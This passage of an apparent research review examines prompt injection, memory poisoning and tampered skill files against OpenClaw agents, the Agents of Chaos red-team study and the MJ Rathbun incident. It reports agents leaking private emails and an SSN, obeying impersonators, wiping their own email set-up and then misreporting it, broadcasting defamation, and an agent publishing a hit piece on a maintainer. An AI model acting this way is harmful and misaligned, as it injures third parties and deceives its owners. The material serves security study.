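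The totals depend heavily on how many attempts the researchers made through each channel. Opus 4.6 obeyed 18 of the 169 instructions, and 15 of those were in group chats. If all five channels counted equally, its rate would be about 30 percent instead of 10.7. The researchers also tried each instruction only once, and a model may respond differently the second time.

### A post read today and a task next week

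A note that an agent saves from a post can outlast the post, so the attacker no longer needs to catch the agent at the right moment. The agent may have no task to which the post applies when it reads it, but a week later its owner may ask for something related, which would give the agent both the occasion and the authority to act. Wang, Ba and colleagues describe planted memories that lie dormant until the agent recalls them during a later task.

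Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment that most closely resembles Moltbook, in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*. They built a private replica of the forum from Moltbook's published code, partly to avoid exposing real agents to manipulated posts. Five OpenClaw agents with different personalities, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, visited the replica during their heartbeats.

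The planted posts contained false claims but no orders. Some recommended a program version with a known security flaw, some praised the riskier of two invented financial services, and some cited academic papers that do not exist. The researchers later asked each agent a question on the same subject and counted how often it repeated the false claim or followed the bad recommendation.

In the first experiment, the question came right after the visit, in the same session. Agreement from every commenter misled the agents more than a moderator's name on the post did. Such agreement is easy to fake on a forum where one person can register many accounts. Posts with both misled the agent with a bold personality in 61 percent of runs and the sceptical agent in 17 percent.

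In the second experiment, the researchers gave the agents some ordinary tasks, asked them in some runs to save notes, then started a new session and asked the question. Without a request to save, no agent stored the false claim. Agents saved it in 27 percent of runs when casually asked to jot down anything interesting, and in 91 percent when explicitly asked to review the session and save useful findings. After the explicit request, the claim misled the agent in the new session 76 percent of the time, or 42 percent when the agent had access to web search.

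The third experiment was more realistic because only one post in 20 was false and OpenClaw trimmed old material as usual. Even after the explicit request, agents saved the false claim in 29 percent of runs and later acted on it in 18 percent, or 11 percent with web search. After the casual request, the claim affected 4 percent of runs.

Owners do ask assistants to remember things, and OpenClaw can also be set to save notes automatically before it condenses a long conversation. But the experiment favoured the attacker, because the researchers always asked about the subject of the planted post, which a real owner might never do. One post in 20 is also a large share for a single false claim, unless the attacker floods the feed. The researchers measured harm in the form of bad advice, and did not test whether a post advising agents to deceive their owners would persist in the same way.

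### Agents with altered files

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, measured what happens after something false or malicious reaches an agent's files. They ran OpenClaw on a Mac Mini with a working Gmail account, the payment service Stripe in test mode and a folder of files. They divided the agent's lasting state into capability (the skills it has installed), identity (the files that describe its character, rules and owner, such as SOUL.md and USER.md) and knowledge (what it remembers, mainly in MEMORY.md).

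The researchers chose 12 harmful outcomes, including the leak of a passport scan, the cancellation of every customer's subscription and the deletion of the agent's own workspace. For each outcome, they first sent a request that could lead to it while the agent's state was intact. Then they altered one kind of state and tried again, usually in a new session. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent went ahead without asking for confirmation. The table shows how often this happened, averaged over five runs.

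| What the researchers altered | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0% | 25.0% | 36.7% | 26.7% |
| Knowledge | 44.2% | 80.8% | 83.3% | 89.2% |
| Identity | 33.1% | 63.1% | 75.4% | 85.4% |
| Capability | 55.4% | 57.7% | 71.5% | 88.5% |

The three kinds of tampering work differently. A false memory can make an unusual act look routine. In one case, the agent's notes falsely recorded that its owner regularly issued refunds, and the agent then refunded a batch of payments after a vague request. A change to the owner's profile can make a stranger look trusted, as when the agent sent credentials to an address that the profile listed as the owner's backup. A skill can contain a harmful script that runs when the agent uses the skill for something else. Without the alterations, the agent refused the harmful action in each of these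 cases.

The high rates apply only once the agent has been altered, and the researchers did not use forum posts to alter it. They sent the agent chat messages asking it to change its files, or they installed the malicious skill themselves. Through these messages, they got three of the four models to write a false fact to MEMORY.md in at least 98 percent of attempts, and Opus 4.6 in 75 percent. An attacker on Moltbook can't normally message the agent as its owner, so altering it would be much harder.

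The two studies used different models and different kinds of false information, so multiplying the share of agents that save a false claim from a forum by the share that act on a false memory would produce a number with little meaning.

*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing outside text. The researchers ran 406 attacks on copies of three agent platforms, planting fake credentials in each copy so that a program could detect leaks. Sixty of the attacks used an outside document, a skill or an ordinary task to try to alter the agent's memory or settings. On OpenClaw, their success rate ranged from 10 percent with Opus 4.6 to 78 percent with GPT-5.1-Codex. The Opus figure is well below the 44 percent that Wang, Tu and colleagues found for altered knowledge, perhaps because the agent trusts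 a document less than a chat message, but the two studies also used different tasks and scoring.

A further 100 attacks hid instructions in a document that the user had asked the agent to read. Some of the instructions were meant to reverse a decision that the agent was supposed to report, for example. The attacks succeeded 17 percent of the time with Opus 4.6 and 58 to 67 percent with the other four models. The agent had more reason to take this document seriously than a stranger's post in a feed, because the user had asked it to read the document.

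### Harmful requests made directly to the agent

If an agent mistakes outside text for its owner's words, as happened in the group chats, the result depends on how it treats harmful requests from its owner. In *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave 205 test requests to OpenClaw and five products built on it. Most were direct instructions, which the researchers grouped by the stages of a break-in, from surveying the target to stealing or destroying data.

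OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 mini carried out about 19 percent of all the requests, including 10 of the 14 to gather intelligence on a target and 16 of the 29 to explore the system it was running on. It carried out none of the 14 for passwords and other credentials and none of the 15 to send data out. QClaw, a version of OpenClaw from the Chinese company Tencent that ran on Claude Sonnet 4, carried out about 55 percent, including 12 of the 14 for credentials and 12 of the 15 to send data out.

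High rates in the early stages are weak evidence of danger. Administrators use the same commands, such as listing open network connections, for routine maintenance, and an owner may have good reason to ask an agent for their own saved password. The later stages are more worrying because a request to copy a credential to a stranger's server has few innocent explanations.

The software around the model also made a large difference. One comparison ran OpenClaw and KimiClaw, a cloud service built on it, on the same model, Kimi K2.5. OpenClaw carried out 50 of the 205 requests and KimiClaw 84. The gap was widest for requests to move from one computer to others on the same network, where OpenClaw carried out one of 12 and KimiClaw eight. Wang, Gao and colleagues attribute this to KimiClaw's looser controls and its greater tendency to continue through several steps.

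A successful attack in any of these tests shows that an agent obeyed a stranger or believed something false, not that it was hostile. The planted text generally worked by looking routine or credible, and the agents in Zenity's laboratory tended to skip posts that pushed them too hard. None of these tests on OpenClaw measured whether reading a call to harm people changes what an agent does.

### How the models compared

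Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest overall attack success rate in each of the three OpenClaw studies that included it, mainly because it resisted malicious written instructions. Wang, Tu and colleagues found that malicious instructions in a skill's text succeeded 75 percent of the time with Sonnet 4.5, 35 percent with GPT-5.4 and 3 percent with Opus 4.6. But when the harm was in a script that came with the skill, Opus 4.6 ran it every time. The script's code never entered its context window, so it could not see the harm. GPT-5.4 sometimes read the scripts first and declined to run them, which lowered the attack success rate to 77 percent.

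Niu and colleagues observed something similar on NemoClaw, NVIDIA's stricter package. In 20 tests where a user asked the agent to run a helper script from a malicious skill, Opus 4.6 ran the harmful part in 16 and GPT-5.4 in 8. A model that follows its user's instructions more faithfully may be more vulnerable when the user unknowingly asks for something harmful.

The ranking of models can also change when attackers adapt. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), which did not test OpenClaw, ran 945 contests in which one model attacked another over several turns. Attacks succeeded against Opus 4.6 in 7.9 percent of contests and against GPT-5.4 in 9.5 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The models had different weaknesses. In 60 repeated contests over a secret the defender had to protect, Opus 4.6 revealed it 30 times, GPT-5.4 six times and Gemini 2.5 Pro three times. When the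 attacker falsely claimed authority, the attack succeeded against Gemini 26 times out of 60 and never against Opus. An owner who chose a model for its overall score might therefore still have picked the one weakest against a particular attack.

### Which defences helped

The simplest defence is to write the agent better instructions. Wang, Tu and colleagues tried three versions with Sonnet 4.5, the model their attacks had affected most. They added safety facts to its memory, cautious principles to its rules, or a skill with a checklist to go through before any consequential act. The checklist worked best, reducing the attacks' success rate from 89 to 18 percent when the attacker had altered the agent's knowledge and from 85 to 9 percent when the attacker had altered its identity. With altered skills the rate was still 64 percent, because a hidden script runs without the model considering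 it.

The checklist also worked this well only if the researchers loaded it at the start of every session. When they just installed it, the agent didn't consult it on its own, and attacks through altered knowledge still succeeded 72 percent of the time. An owner who only installs a security skill may therefore have very little protection.

The same researchers also tried guarding the files by telling agents to show the owner any lasting change and wait for approval before writing it. On average, this reduced the share of malicious changes that the agents made from 87 to 5 percent. It also stopped most legitimate changes, and even the most permissive model wrote only 13 percent of them. The researchers conclude that this in effect stops the agent from learning. That may be too pessimistic, since the instruction tells the agent to wait, not to refuse. An owner who is present could approve a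 harmless change with one reply, though a change proposed during a heartbeat at night would have to wait until morning.

Changes to the software had mixed results. Niu and colleagues compared OpenClaw with NemoClaw and with SeClaw, a variant designed for security. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 53.5 percent of the time on OpenClaw, 51.7 percent on NemoClaw and 34.9 percent on SeClaw. Much of SeClaw's advantage came from leaving out features that attacks used on the other platforms. For example, it does not load plugins (add-ons that run inside the main program) from skills, while malicious plugins succeeded every time on the other two platforms, whatever the model.

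SeClaw helped some models far more than others. GPT-5.4's overall rate fell from 70 to 22 percent, while Opus 4.6's hardly changed. On attacks that altered memory or settings, Opus 4.6's rate was higher on SeClaw than on OpenClaw, at 32 percent compared with 10. SeClaw's memory integrity check made almost no difference on average to the attacks it was meant to stop. This is a poor result for the danger most relevant to Moltbook, that an agent saves a note from a post and keeps it in memory after the post is gone.

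The strongest result came from checking each tool call before it ran. Zhao and colleagues scanned incoming text for suspicious patterns, then used a second program to compare every requested action with fixed rules and allow it, block it or hold it for a person to review. With GPT-5.3-Codex, this reduced the attack success rate from 27 percent to zero. In a separate set of harmless tasks, the program held eight of 899 tool calls for review and blocked one, which makes it much less disruptive for the owner than a gate that stops every command.

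However, the researchers wrote the rules with these attacks in mind and tried them with only one model. They also counted a call awaiting review as a stopped attack, so the result of zero assumes that the person would have refused it. Many of the harmless tasks used tools that the custom rules did not cover, and an owner with more sensitive accounts would probably see more interruptions.

### Results that newer versions may have changed

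Some of these figures come from software that has since changed. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues used the OpenClaw version of 24 January 2026, in which heartbeats with nothing to report could remain in the session's history. Three weeks later, a developer proposed removing them. Removing them narrows the route from the forum to the agent's memory but does not close it, because the heartbeat still shared the owner's session. Claude Haiku 4.5 was also a small model, and OpenClaw's developers say small models are easier to hijack. The 55 percent figure for QClaw was measured with Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025.

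The newest models in the OpenClaw tests were Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, from early 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. Zhao and colleagues note that Anthropic's documentation for two of these models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, includes results on prompt injection. Those results come partly from a mostly private set of attacks and do not show how often the models would obey a stranger's text inside OpenClaw.

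Newer models may well resist such text better, but this isn't guaranteed. In the tests by Niu and colleagues, attacks on OpenClaw succeeded 70 percent of the time with GPT-5.4 and 67 percent with the older GPT-5.1-Codex. A better model also gives no protection against scripts it never reads. All of these tests predate OpenClaw 2.0, but under that version's default settings a harmful command that got past the model would still run.

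## Agents with email and shell access under test: the Agents of Chaos study

Controlled tests plant a text and count how often an agent obeys it, so they leave out much of what happens when people talk to a personal agent and argue with it for days. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six OpenClaw agents email accounts and shell access and invited twenty AI researchers to try to break them for two weeks in February 2026. Unlike the forum archives, the study's logs record what the agents did as well as what they wrote.

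### Six agents and twenty researchers

Four of the agents, Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn, ran on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The other two, Doug and Mira, ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent ran around the clock in its own virtual machine on a rented server. It talked to its owner, the researchers and sometimes other agents on the chat service Discord, and used a ProtonMail account for email. The agents could rewrite their memory and OpenClaw's usual workspace files. They could also run any shell command, in some cases with administrator rights.

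The team first gave the agents the names of people in the lab and told them to send each person a greeting. After that, the researchers could test the agents however they liked. They tried impersonation, flattery, false urgency and instructions hidden in documents.

A later web version of Agents of Chaos, with links to the logs, states that unrestricted shell access and the lack of tool restrictions departed from OpenClaw's defaults. The departure is smaller than it sounds, because a new OpenClaw installation at the time already ran shell commands without asking for approval. Li and colleagues also report, citing Microsoft, that most users who get approval prompts set them to approve everything of the same type.

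The larger departure was that the study deliberately let strangers talk to the agents. OpenClaw's developers advise owners not to allow this through channels such as Discord. The authors call the result a "homebrewed multi-agent & multi-user system", so the study provides little evidence about an agent that receives messages only from its owner. An agent on Moltbook does read strangers' posts, but it receives them as tool output, which models obey less readily than chat messages.

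In other ways the laboratory setup was safer than a hobbyist's. The virtual machines held nobody's personal files, and Jarvis's owner and the owner's bank account were fictional.

### Eleven cases or sixteen

*Agents of Chaos* lists eleven case studies in its abstract but ten in its section on procedure, and the web timeline has sixteen. The timeline includes the eleven cases and five failed attempts, which are described separately. The "ten" is probably left over from an earlier draft, since the eleventh case took place after the two weeks had ended.

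| Cases | Subject | In the paper | On the timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | Destroyed mail set-up, obedience to strangers, leaked emails, endless tasks, overloaded mail server, censored answers, pressure through guilt, impersonation of the owner | Case studies | Harmful |
| 9–11 | Shared skills, a planted "constitution", a defamatory broadcast | Case studies | Community |
| 12 | A malicious broadcast that the agent refused to send | Failed attempts | Community |
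| 13–16 | Refusals to forge or alter email, a rejected impostor, a warning between agents | Failed attempts | Defensive |

Not all eleven cases were security breaches. In case 6, Moonshot's service cut off Quinn's answers about politically sensitive subjects such as a Hong Kong court case, and in case 9 two agents solved a harmless problem together.

### The agent that disabled its own email

In the first case, a researcher who was not Ash's owner emailed it a made-up password and asked it to keep the secret. Ash agreed, then mentioned on a public Discord channel that a secret existed. The researcher asked it to delete the email, but Ash had no tool for deleting messages. When she kept pressing, Ash looked for other ways and offered what it called a nuclear option, a reset of the whole email set-up on its machine. It asked her to confirm and did the reset once she had.

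Ash reported that the secret was gone, but its owner could still see the email on ProtonMail's website because the reset had affected only the software on Ash's machine. The reset left Ash unable to use its email until the owner reinstalled the program.

A stranger started this, and Ash's broad control over its own machine made it possible, but Ash also lacked a tool for deleting a single message. With one, it would have had no reason to remove the entire mail program, so that narrow extra permission would probably have prevented the harm.

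The next day the owner asked Ash to summarise what had happened and post about it. Ash wrote on Moltbook that "Nuclear options work" and that it could refuse harmful requests even from authority figures. Another agent, outside the laboratory, then put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing the password, although the researcher had sent it to Ash. Anyone who read only the forum would have got a false account of what Ash had done from both agents.

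An ordinary post could also do harm directly. Ash published an account of its first week on Discord and Moltbook that named six researchers without their consent. Agents of Chaos calls this post autonomous and refers back to the email case, in which the owner had asked for a post. The log dates suggest that these were two different posts, so it is unclear whether anyone requested the one with the names. One of the six used Ash's apology to demand more and more. Ash deleted names from its memory, showed him what it had removed, agreed to leave the server and stopped answering other people, but it refused to erase its memory file completely. Its owner ended the episode by telling Ash that the server belonged to Ash and that it should remove anyone who wanted it gone.

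### Obedience to people who were not the owner

Researchers asked Doug and Mira to list folders, create and move files and transfer data, often without giving a reason. The agents used the shell to do most of this without involving their owner, but refused plainly suspicious requests, such as handing over their configuration files. The immediate damage was small. The owner paid for the work, and strangers learned how the machine was organised.

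Email produced worse results. One researcher complained to Ash that his messages had gone missing, accused it of disregarding his privacy and said he was running out of time. He then asked for a table of all emails since the previous day so he could find his own. Ash sent him 124 records with senders and subjects, most of them unrelated to him, and later the text of nine unrelated emails.

Jarvis refused when a researcher asked directly for the Social Security number in an email, but when he asked for the whole email, it gave him the full text, including the Social Security number and bank account details. Running Jarvis in a virtual machine did not prevent this.

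An attacker could also pose as the owner. A researcher changed his Discord name to that of Ash's owner, but Ash noticed because the account's ID number had not changed. When he opened a new private channel under the same name, Ash had no record there of the earlier conversation and accepted him as the owner. On his instructions, it wiped the files that held its memory and character, changed its name and gave him administrative control. "Agents of Chaos" suggests writing the owner's ID number into the agent's standing instructions, which would help on Discord but not on every other service.

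No agent in these cases expressed any hostility to its owner. The harm came from helpfulness towards whoever was talking.

### A false accusation sent by email

On 19 February, after the main study had ended, a researcher used the same impersonation to tell Ash that a man named Haman Harasha was trying to harm its owner and all Jews. The name is Hebrew for "Haman the wicked", the villain of the biblical Book of Esther, so she was not accusing a real person. She told Ash to warn all its email contacts and to ask other agents to write about him on Moltbook.

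Ash emailed everyone on its mailing list and others, and within minutes people in the study were asking her about the message. It also tried to post on Moltbook, but the site had suspended its account for an unrelated reason. According to the session log's title, Ash contacted more than 52 agents.

A person started the campaign and ordered its spread, and the agent could carry it out because it had an email account. The damage was unwanted mail and a defamatory claim about an invented man, but the same message about a real person could have hurt someone. Agents of Chaos presents the case as one about reputation among agents, but does not report that any other agent repeated the accusation. The case shows that one agent broadcast a slander on request, but not whether others would pass it on.

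### How practices spread from agent to agent

The clearest attempt to spread bad behaviour began when a researcher proposed that he and Ash write a "constitution" for the Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory file. The document was on a public website where the researcher could edit it at any time, so he could change Ash's instructions without touching Ash's files. Moltbook's heartbeat file works the same way.

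He then added "holidays" to the constitution, each with its own rules. On "Agents' Security Test Day", Ash was supposed to get other agents to shut down, and it sent Flux six manipulative emails. He also added a list of banned members. Ash could remove people from the server, and when he asked it to enforce the list, it removed several researchers.

Ash also sent Jarvis the link and explained the constitution, although neither the researcher nor the document had told Ash to. *Agents of Chaos* concludes that this extended the attacker's reach to a second agent. It did give him an opportunity to influence Jarvis, but the paper does not describe Jarvis following the rules or Flux shutting down. The only damage it reports is the removal of people from the server.

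Useful practices spread more completely between the agents. Doug had learned, with human help, how to download research papers, and a researcher asked it to teach Mira. The first command failed because the website blocked Mira's machine as a suspected robot. Mira reported the error, Doug suggested alternatives, and a different web address worked. The agents needed only Discord and the shell, and the same tools would be enough to pass on a harmful command and correct it until it ran.

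One agent could also make another more cautious. A researcher had asked both Doug and Mira to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied, though they ran on the same model and had the same owner. Later the owner reminded them to check their email, and both posted summaries of their recent work in a shared channel. Doug told Mira that the researcher was probing their files. Mira agreed and said it would stop complying with such requests from the researcher.

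The authors then searched Mira's memory files for this new rule but did not find it, so Mira may have gone back to obeying in its next session. Likewise, an agent's agreement with another agent's hostile ideas in a conversation is weak evidence of a lasting change unless the agent also writes the ideas down.

### The broadcast that an agent refused to send

Case 12 comes closest to a hostile post that works as an instruction. A researcher asked an agent to publish a fake system notice, "Protocol Sync v4.0.2", on what the paper calls a simulated Moltbook. The notice contained encoded instructions for any agent reading it to send its identifiers to an outside email address and spread a false story that the servers were about to be wiped.

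The agent decoded the text, described it as an attempt to steal data and refused to publish it. The researcher tried again with the commands in an image, with fake settings that supposedly switched safety off, and with more than 14 variations on invented administrator tags. The agent refused every time, and no damage occurred. The attempt tested whether an agent would spread such a message, not whether agents that read it would obey it.

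Other agents also refused requests they were able to carry out. Ash would not forge the sender's address on an email, even when the researcher said it was a harmless exercise. Jarvis, which had already given away private emails, refused to alter the stored copies, although it shared a disk with the mail server. In both cases the refusal came from the model, since no approval gate or tool restriction blocked the action.

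A researcher emailed the agents Doug and Mira, claiming to be their real owner and saying that an impostor had taken over his accounts. Both agents rightly rejected the story, but their check was weak because they asked the owner on Discord, where they would have reached the impostor if the story had been true.

The agents tended to refuse requests that looked like attacks and accept those that looked like office work. Zenity's agents had responded to Moltbook posts in much the same way.

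### How rarely the agents started anything

OpenClaw's heartbeat and scheduled jobs gave the agents a way to pursue goals on their own. The researchers expected, for example, that an agent that needed an email account would write the steps into its checklist and do a few each time it woke. The agents did this very rarely or not at all. They usually asked their owners for detailed instructions, and Ash did so even after its owner had told it to act autonomously. People started most of the actions in the study.

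In the original version of the paper, Shapira and colleagues say that faulty software may explain some of the agents' passivity. Scheduled jobs often failed to run until the team upgraded OpenClaw on 10 February. Even after the upgrade, though, the team did not see the agents organise their own work without explicit instructions.

The agents needed supervision even on tasks their owners had given them. When an owner told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, it kept replying to messages it had already answered. Fixing this took several days of rewording the instruction, and the owner eventually restricted the agent to unread mail.

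Other material from the same laboratory makes the agents look more active. Bau Lab's *How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (2026) counts 707 edits to text files by Ash, Doug and Mira over 22 days. It reports that Ash wrote a 13,000-word analysis of Moltbook, that Doug and Mira wrote a long essay on how agents think, and that no researcher prompted either piece. The lab's promotional page, *OpenClaw AI Agents*, says that agents repaired a broken email connection at three in the morning "without being asked".

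Some claims on the promotional page don't fit the paper. The page says that nobody told the agents how to set up email. According to the paper's appendix, Ash could not register an account, a person had to help, and a separate coding assistant guided the team through much of the rest. Mira's profile on the page makes its first emails to the lab sound spontaneous, but the researchers had told the agents to send greetings.

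The essays are harder to explain away. An agent can write an essay nobody requested during a session that a person or a timer began, so both accounts may be right. In other cases too, the agents seldom began a project but often added to one. When a researcher asked Ash to monitor a file, it started two background programs with no end point and reported that the set-up was complete. When another test had Ash and Flux reply to each other, they designed a protocol that nobody had asked for to coordinate agents.

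### What this implies for an agent that posts a threat

A hostile post predicts harm only if the agent that wrote it acts without being asked, and this study suggests that agents of early 2026 seldom did. An agent that does not plan its own email set-up seems unlikely to spend several nights preparing revenge on its owner. Even agents with almost every permission were passive, so permissions alone did not produce initiative.

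But the researchers did not test hostile agents. None of the six agents had a villain's persona, and nobody checked whether an agent that had written a threat later behaved differently. The study was also far too small to detect rare acts. Six agents with a heartbeat every 30 minutes have about 4,000 heartbeats in two weeks. At the invented rate used earlier, one unasked act in 28,000 heartbeats, such an act would occur in about one study of this size out of seven, even if all six agents were hostile and every heartbeat fired.

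Owners and developers can also supply the initiative that an agent lacks. *GenericAgent* (2026), which covers a different agent program, describes a session that began when the software told the agent that its user had been away for more than 30 minutes. The agent then chose its own task from built-in routines for inspecting and improving its system, under a policy that ruled out payments, publishing and destructive changes. If an owner wrote a hostile routine into an agent's heartbeat checklist and set no such policy, the agent would not have to think of the routine itself.

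The finding is less reassuring about posts that work as instructions. The laboratory's agents were most likely to do something unrequested in the middle of a task, and an agent reading Moltbook during a heartbeat is already doing one. A post can also supply the detailed instructions that these agents kept asking their owners for.

### Why there are no rates

Agents of Chaos uses a method common in security testing, in which demonstrating a weakness "requires only a single concrete counterexample". Ash's reset shows that an agent can wipe its email program for a stranger, but not whether this happens in one such conversation out of two or one out of a thousand.

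*Agents of Chaos* cannot give a success rate for its attacks, because the researchers did not record every failure and kept changing their approach until something worked. Several people tried to impersonate Ash's owner and failed before one of them thought of opening a new channel. With the constitution, Ash refused about half the time, and the researcher reworded the rules after each refusal until it complied. That half is not comparable to the success rates in controlled tests, because the attack kept changing in response to the agent. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) could report an average success rate above 60 percent for attacks on OpenClaw because it ran a fixed set of 30 cases for each kind of file.

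The cases also don't allow a comparison between models. Ash, which ran on Kimi K2.5, appears in at least seven of the eleven, but it may have had more visitors than the others. The study can identify the tool behind each incident, but it had no group of agents with fewer permissions, so it can't show how many incidents a stricter set-up would have prevented.

Two findings changed after the first version of the paper. That version reported that a conversation between Ash and Flux, in which each had to reply to the other, went on for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. According to the revised version, it lasted about an hour and the agents stopped it themselves. The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email* still gives nine days. The first version also stated that Ash readily followed the holiday rules, leaving out the refusals. Both corrections make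 the agents look less reckless. The logs made these corrections possible, and Bau Lab's *Suggestions* collects further proposed corrections, each with evidence from the logs.

### Repeating such cases with newer models

Stronger models have appeared since February 2026, so the study cannot show how current agents would respond to the same people.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) offers a cheap way to investigate that question for known incidents. Its software agents rebuild an incident as a simulation and test five models in it, at a cost of $3.28 per incident for all five. Ordinary code then checks the final state of the simulated system for harm. That check would have caught Ash's false report that the secret was gone, because the email was still in the mailbox. In one simulation, several agents relay messages and share memory, much like those on the laboratory's Discord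 servers.

Rebuilding a case and running it many times would give the rates that the live study lacks. It would be harder to reproduce a researcher who reads each refusal, rewords the request and tries again.

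## When agents acted against or without people's wishes: incident reports

In February 2026, while researchers were testing the six laboratory agents, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. The laboratory agents had rarely started anything themselves, so people asked whether this one had. The case is unusually well documented because Shambaugh collected evidence and the agent's owner later came forward anonymously.

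### The rejected code

Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, which people download about 130 million times a month. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that poor contributions written with AI had become such a burden that the volunteers accepted new code only if a person took part and could show that they understood it.

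Outsiders offer code to such a project through a pull request, a proposed change that a maintainer can merge or close. MJ Rathbun's pull request replaced a slow operation with a faster one in three files. *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), a log that the agent published on its blog, reports that the change reduced the operation's running time from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds, or by 36 percent. Shambaugh closed the request and explained that he had intended the task for human contributors.

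Matplotlib sets aside some easy tasks so that new programmers can learn how the project works. Shambaugh had spent longer describing and measuring this one than it would have taken him to make the change himself, and he saw no point in spending that effort on an agent that would not stay. The maintainers later decided that the gain was too fragile and varied too much between computers, so they would not have merged the code no matter who submitted it.

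### The attack and the apology

The agent searched Shambaugh's GitHub record and found at least seven of his performance improvements that matplotlib had accepted. In a post of about 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", it accused him of hypocrisy because the project had merged his 25 percent speedup but closed the agent's 36 percent one. It also wrote that a capable machine had threatened his sense of his own value and that he was protecting his "little fiefdom". Shambaugh says the agent also looked up personal information about him on the wider internet and presented invented details as facts.

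It then commented on the closed pull request with a link to the post, telling Shambaugh to judge the code and not the coder. Willison (2026) reproduced the comment in a summary of the exchange on his blog the next day.

In a second post, *Two Hours of War*, the agent listed its steps and the lessons it drew from them, such as "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back". It said it would watch how Shambaugh responded, consider appealing to the other maintainers, keep contributing code, and record future incidents to build a case for the rights of AI contributors.

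The agent's later behaviour was milder. It apologised in the discussion under the pull request and in a new post, though it left the original attack online. It kept sending code to other projects, but Shambaugh knew of no further attack when he reviewed the evidence. The agent had announced a longer fight and ran for six more days with every tool it needed, so a prediction based on its announcement would have been wrong. Shambaugh also reports no earlier threat that could have warned him of the first attack.

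The attack did not get the code into matplotlib, and in his first post Shambaugh called it ineffectual. The next day he wrote that it had worked, because by his rough estimate about a quarter of the comments he had seen took the agent's side. Those comments mostly came from places where people had linked directly to the agent's blog, so readers saw its version first.

Ars Technica, a technology news site, published an article about the case that attributed quotations to Shambaugh he had never written. His site blocks AI programs from reading it, and he guessed that a chatbot had made up the quotations as a result. Ars Technica admitted that AI had produced them and withdrew the article.

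Shambaugh considers himself an unusually well-prepared target. He recognised the author as an agent, so he did not have to fear an obsessive stranger who might want to hurt him. He had already removed his personal details from data brokers, which sell such information, and had time to draft a reply the same day.

### What the attack required

The agent worked through the command line. Its log lists the commands it used to read Shambaugh's public record, publish the post and comment on the pull request. The log also records small failures, such as a program it couldn't find without the full path and a link it had to correct. The GitHub records that Shambaugh examined match this account.

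But the attack did not need shell access. Anyone with a GitHub account can use a browser to read another user's public contributions, comment on a pull request and publish a website through GitHub Pages, the site's hosting service. One login covered the code, the comment and the blog. If the owner had denied the agent a shell but signed it in to GitHub in a browser, it could still have done the same thing.

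This kind of harm comes from publishing the hostile text itself, so an agent that can post on Moltbook already has most of what it needs to cause it. MJ Rathbun's post was more harmful than a typical manifesto because it named a real person and appeared where his colleagues would see it.

The owner's precautions did not protect Shambaugh. Shambaugh reports that the agent ran in a sandboxed virtual machine with its own accounts, which kept the owner's personal data out of its reach. This was a careful setup by hobbyist standards, but the agent needed the public internet to do its job, and the sandbox did not protect the people it dealt with there. Requiring approval before publishing could have stopped the attack if somebody had read the draft, but the owner had set up the agent to avoid having to do that.

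### The owner's account and the persona file

Six days after the attack, the owner published an anonymous statement that called the project a social experiment to test whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also reports that the owner switched between models from several companies. According to Shambaugh, the owner did this so that no single company would have the full picture of what the agent was doing.

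The owner had told the agent to create scheduled jobs for almost everything, including checking for mentions of its name, finding projects, opening pull requests and answering replies. They had also told it to blog often so they could read about its work instead of receiving messages. When the agent reported a comment, the owner usually answered with a few words such as "you respond, dont ask me".

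The laboratory agents had lacked initiative, but MJ Rathbun's owner had given it standing instructions to wake up, check its pull request and write about what had happened, so nobody had to prompt it to do these things. The model only had to choose what kind of post to write.

The owner denied telling the agent to attack Shambaugh and denied reading the post before it appeared. Between these denials, however, the owner wrote that they "did tell it what to say or how to respond". They probably left out the word "not", since the statement contains other slips, but the error makes their denial less clear. The owner also said that when the agent reported the bad reaction, they told it only to act more professionally. They did not explain why they kept it running for six days after the attack.

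The owner also published the agent's SOUL.md. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, not to back down when it was right, and not to let people or other AIs intimidate it. The only rule it described as real was not to be obnoxious or leak private information, and everything else was "fair game". It contained no instruction to attack anyone. Shambaugh found it remarkable that the file was so ordinary, because people usually need elaborate prompts to get around a model's training and make it behave badly.

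The file still fits the attack fairly well, since an agent told to resist bullying may treat a closed pull request as bullying. One commenter on Hacker News argued that people value calling out hypocrisy and that AI companies reinforce this value in training, so the agent's main mistake was misunderstanding why Shambaugh had rejected its code. Another pointed out that human programmers have long written furious posts about rejected contributions. The internet text used to train models presumably includes many of these posts.

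### Who was behind the attack

Shambaugh estimated a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without its owner's direction or approval, a 20 percent chance that the owner directed or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a person wrote it while posing as an agent. These are the target's own estimates, but he published his evidence for each.

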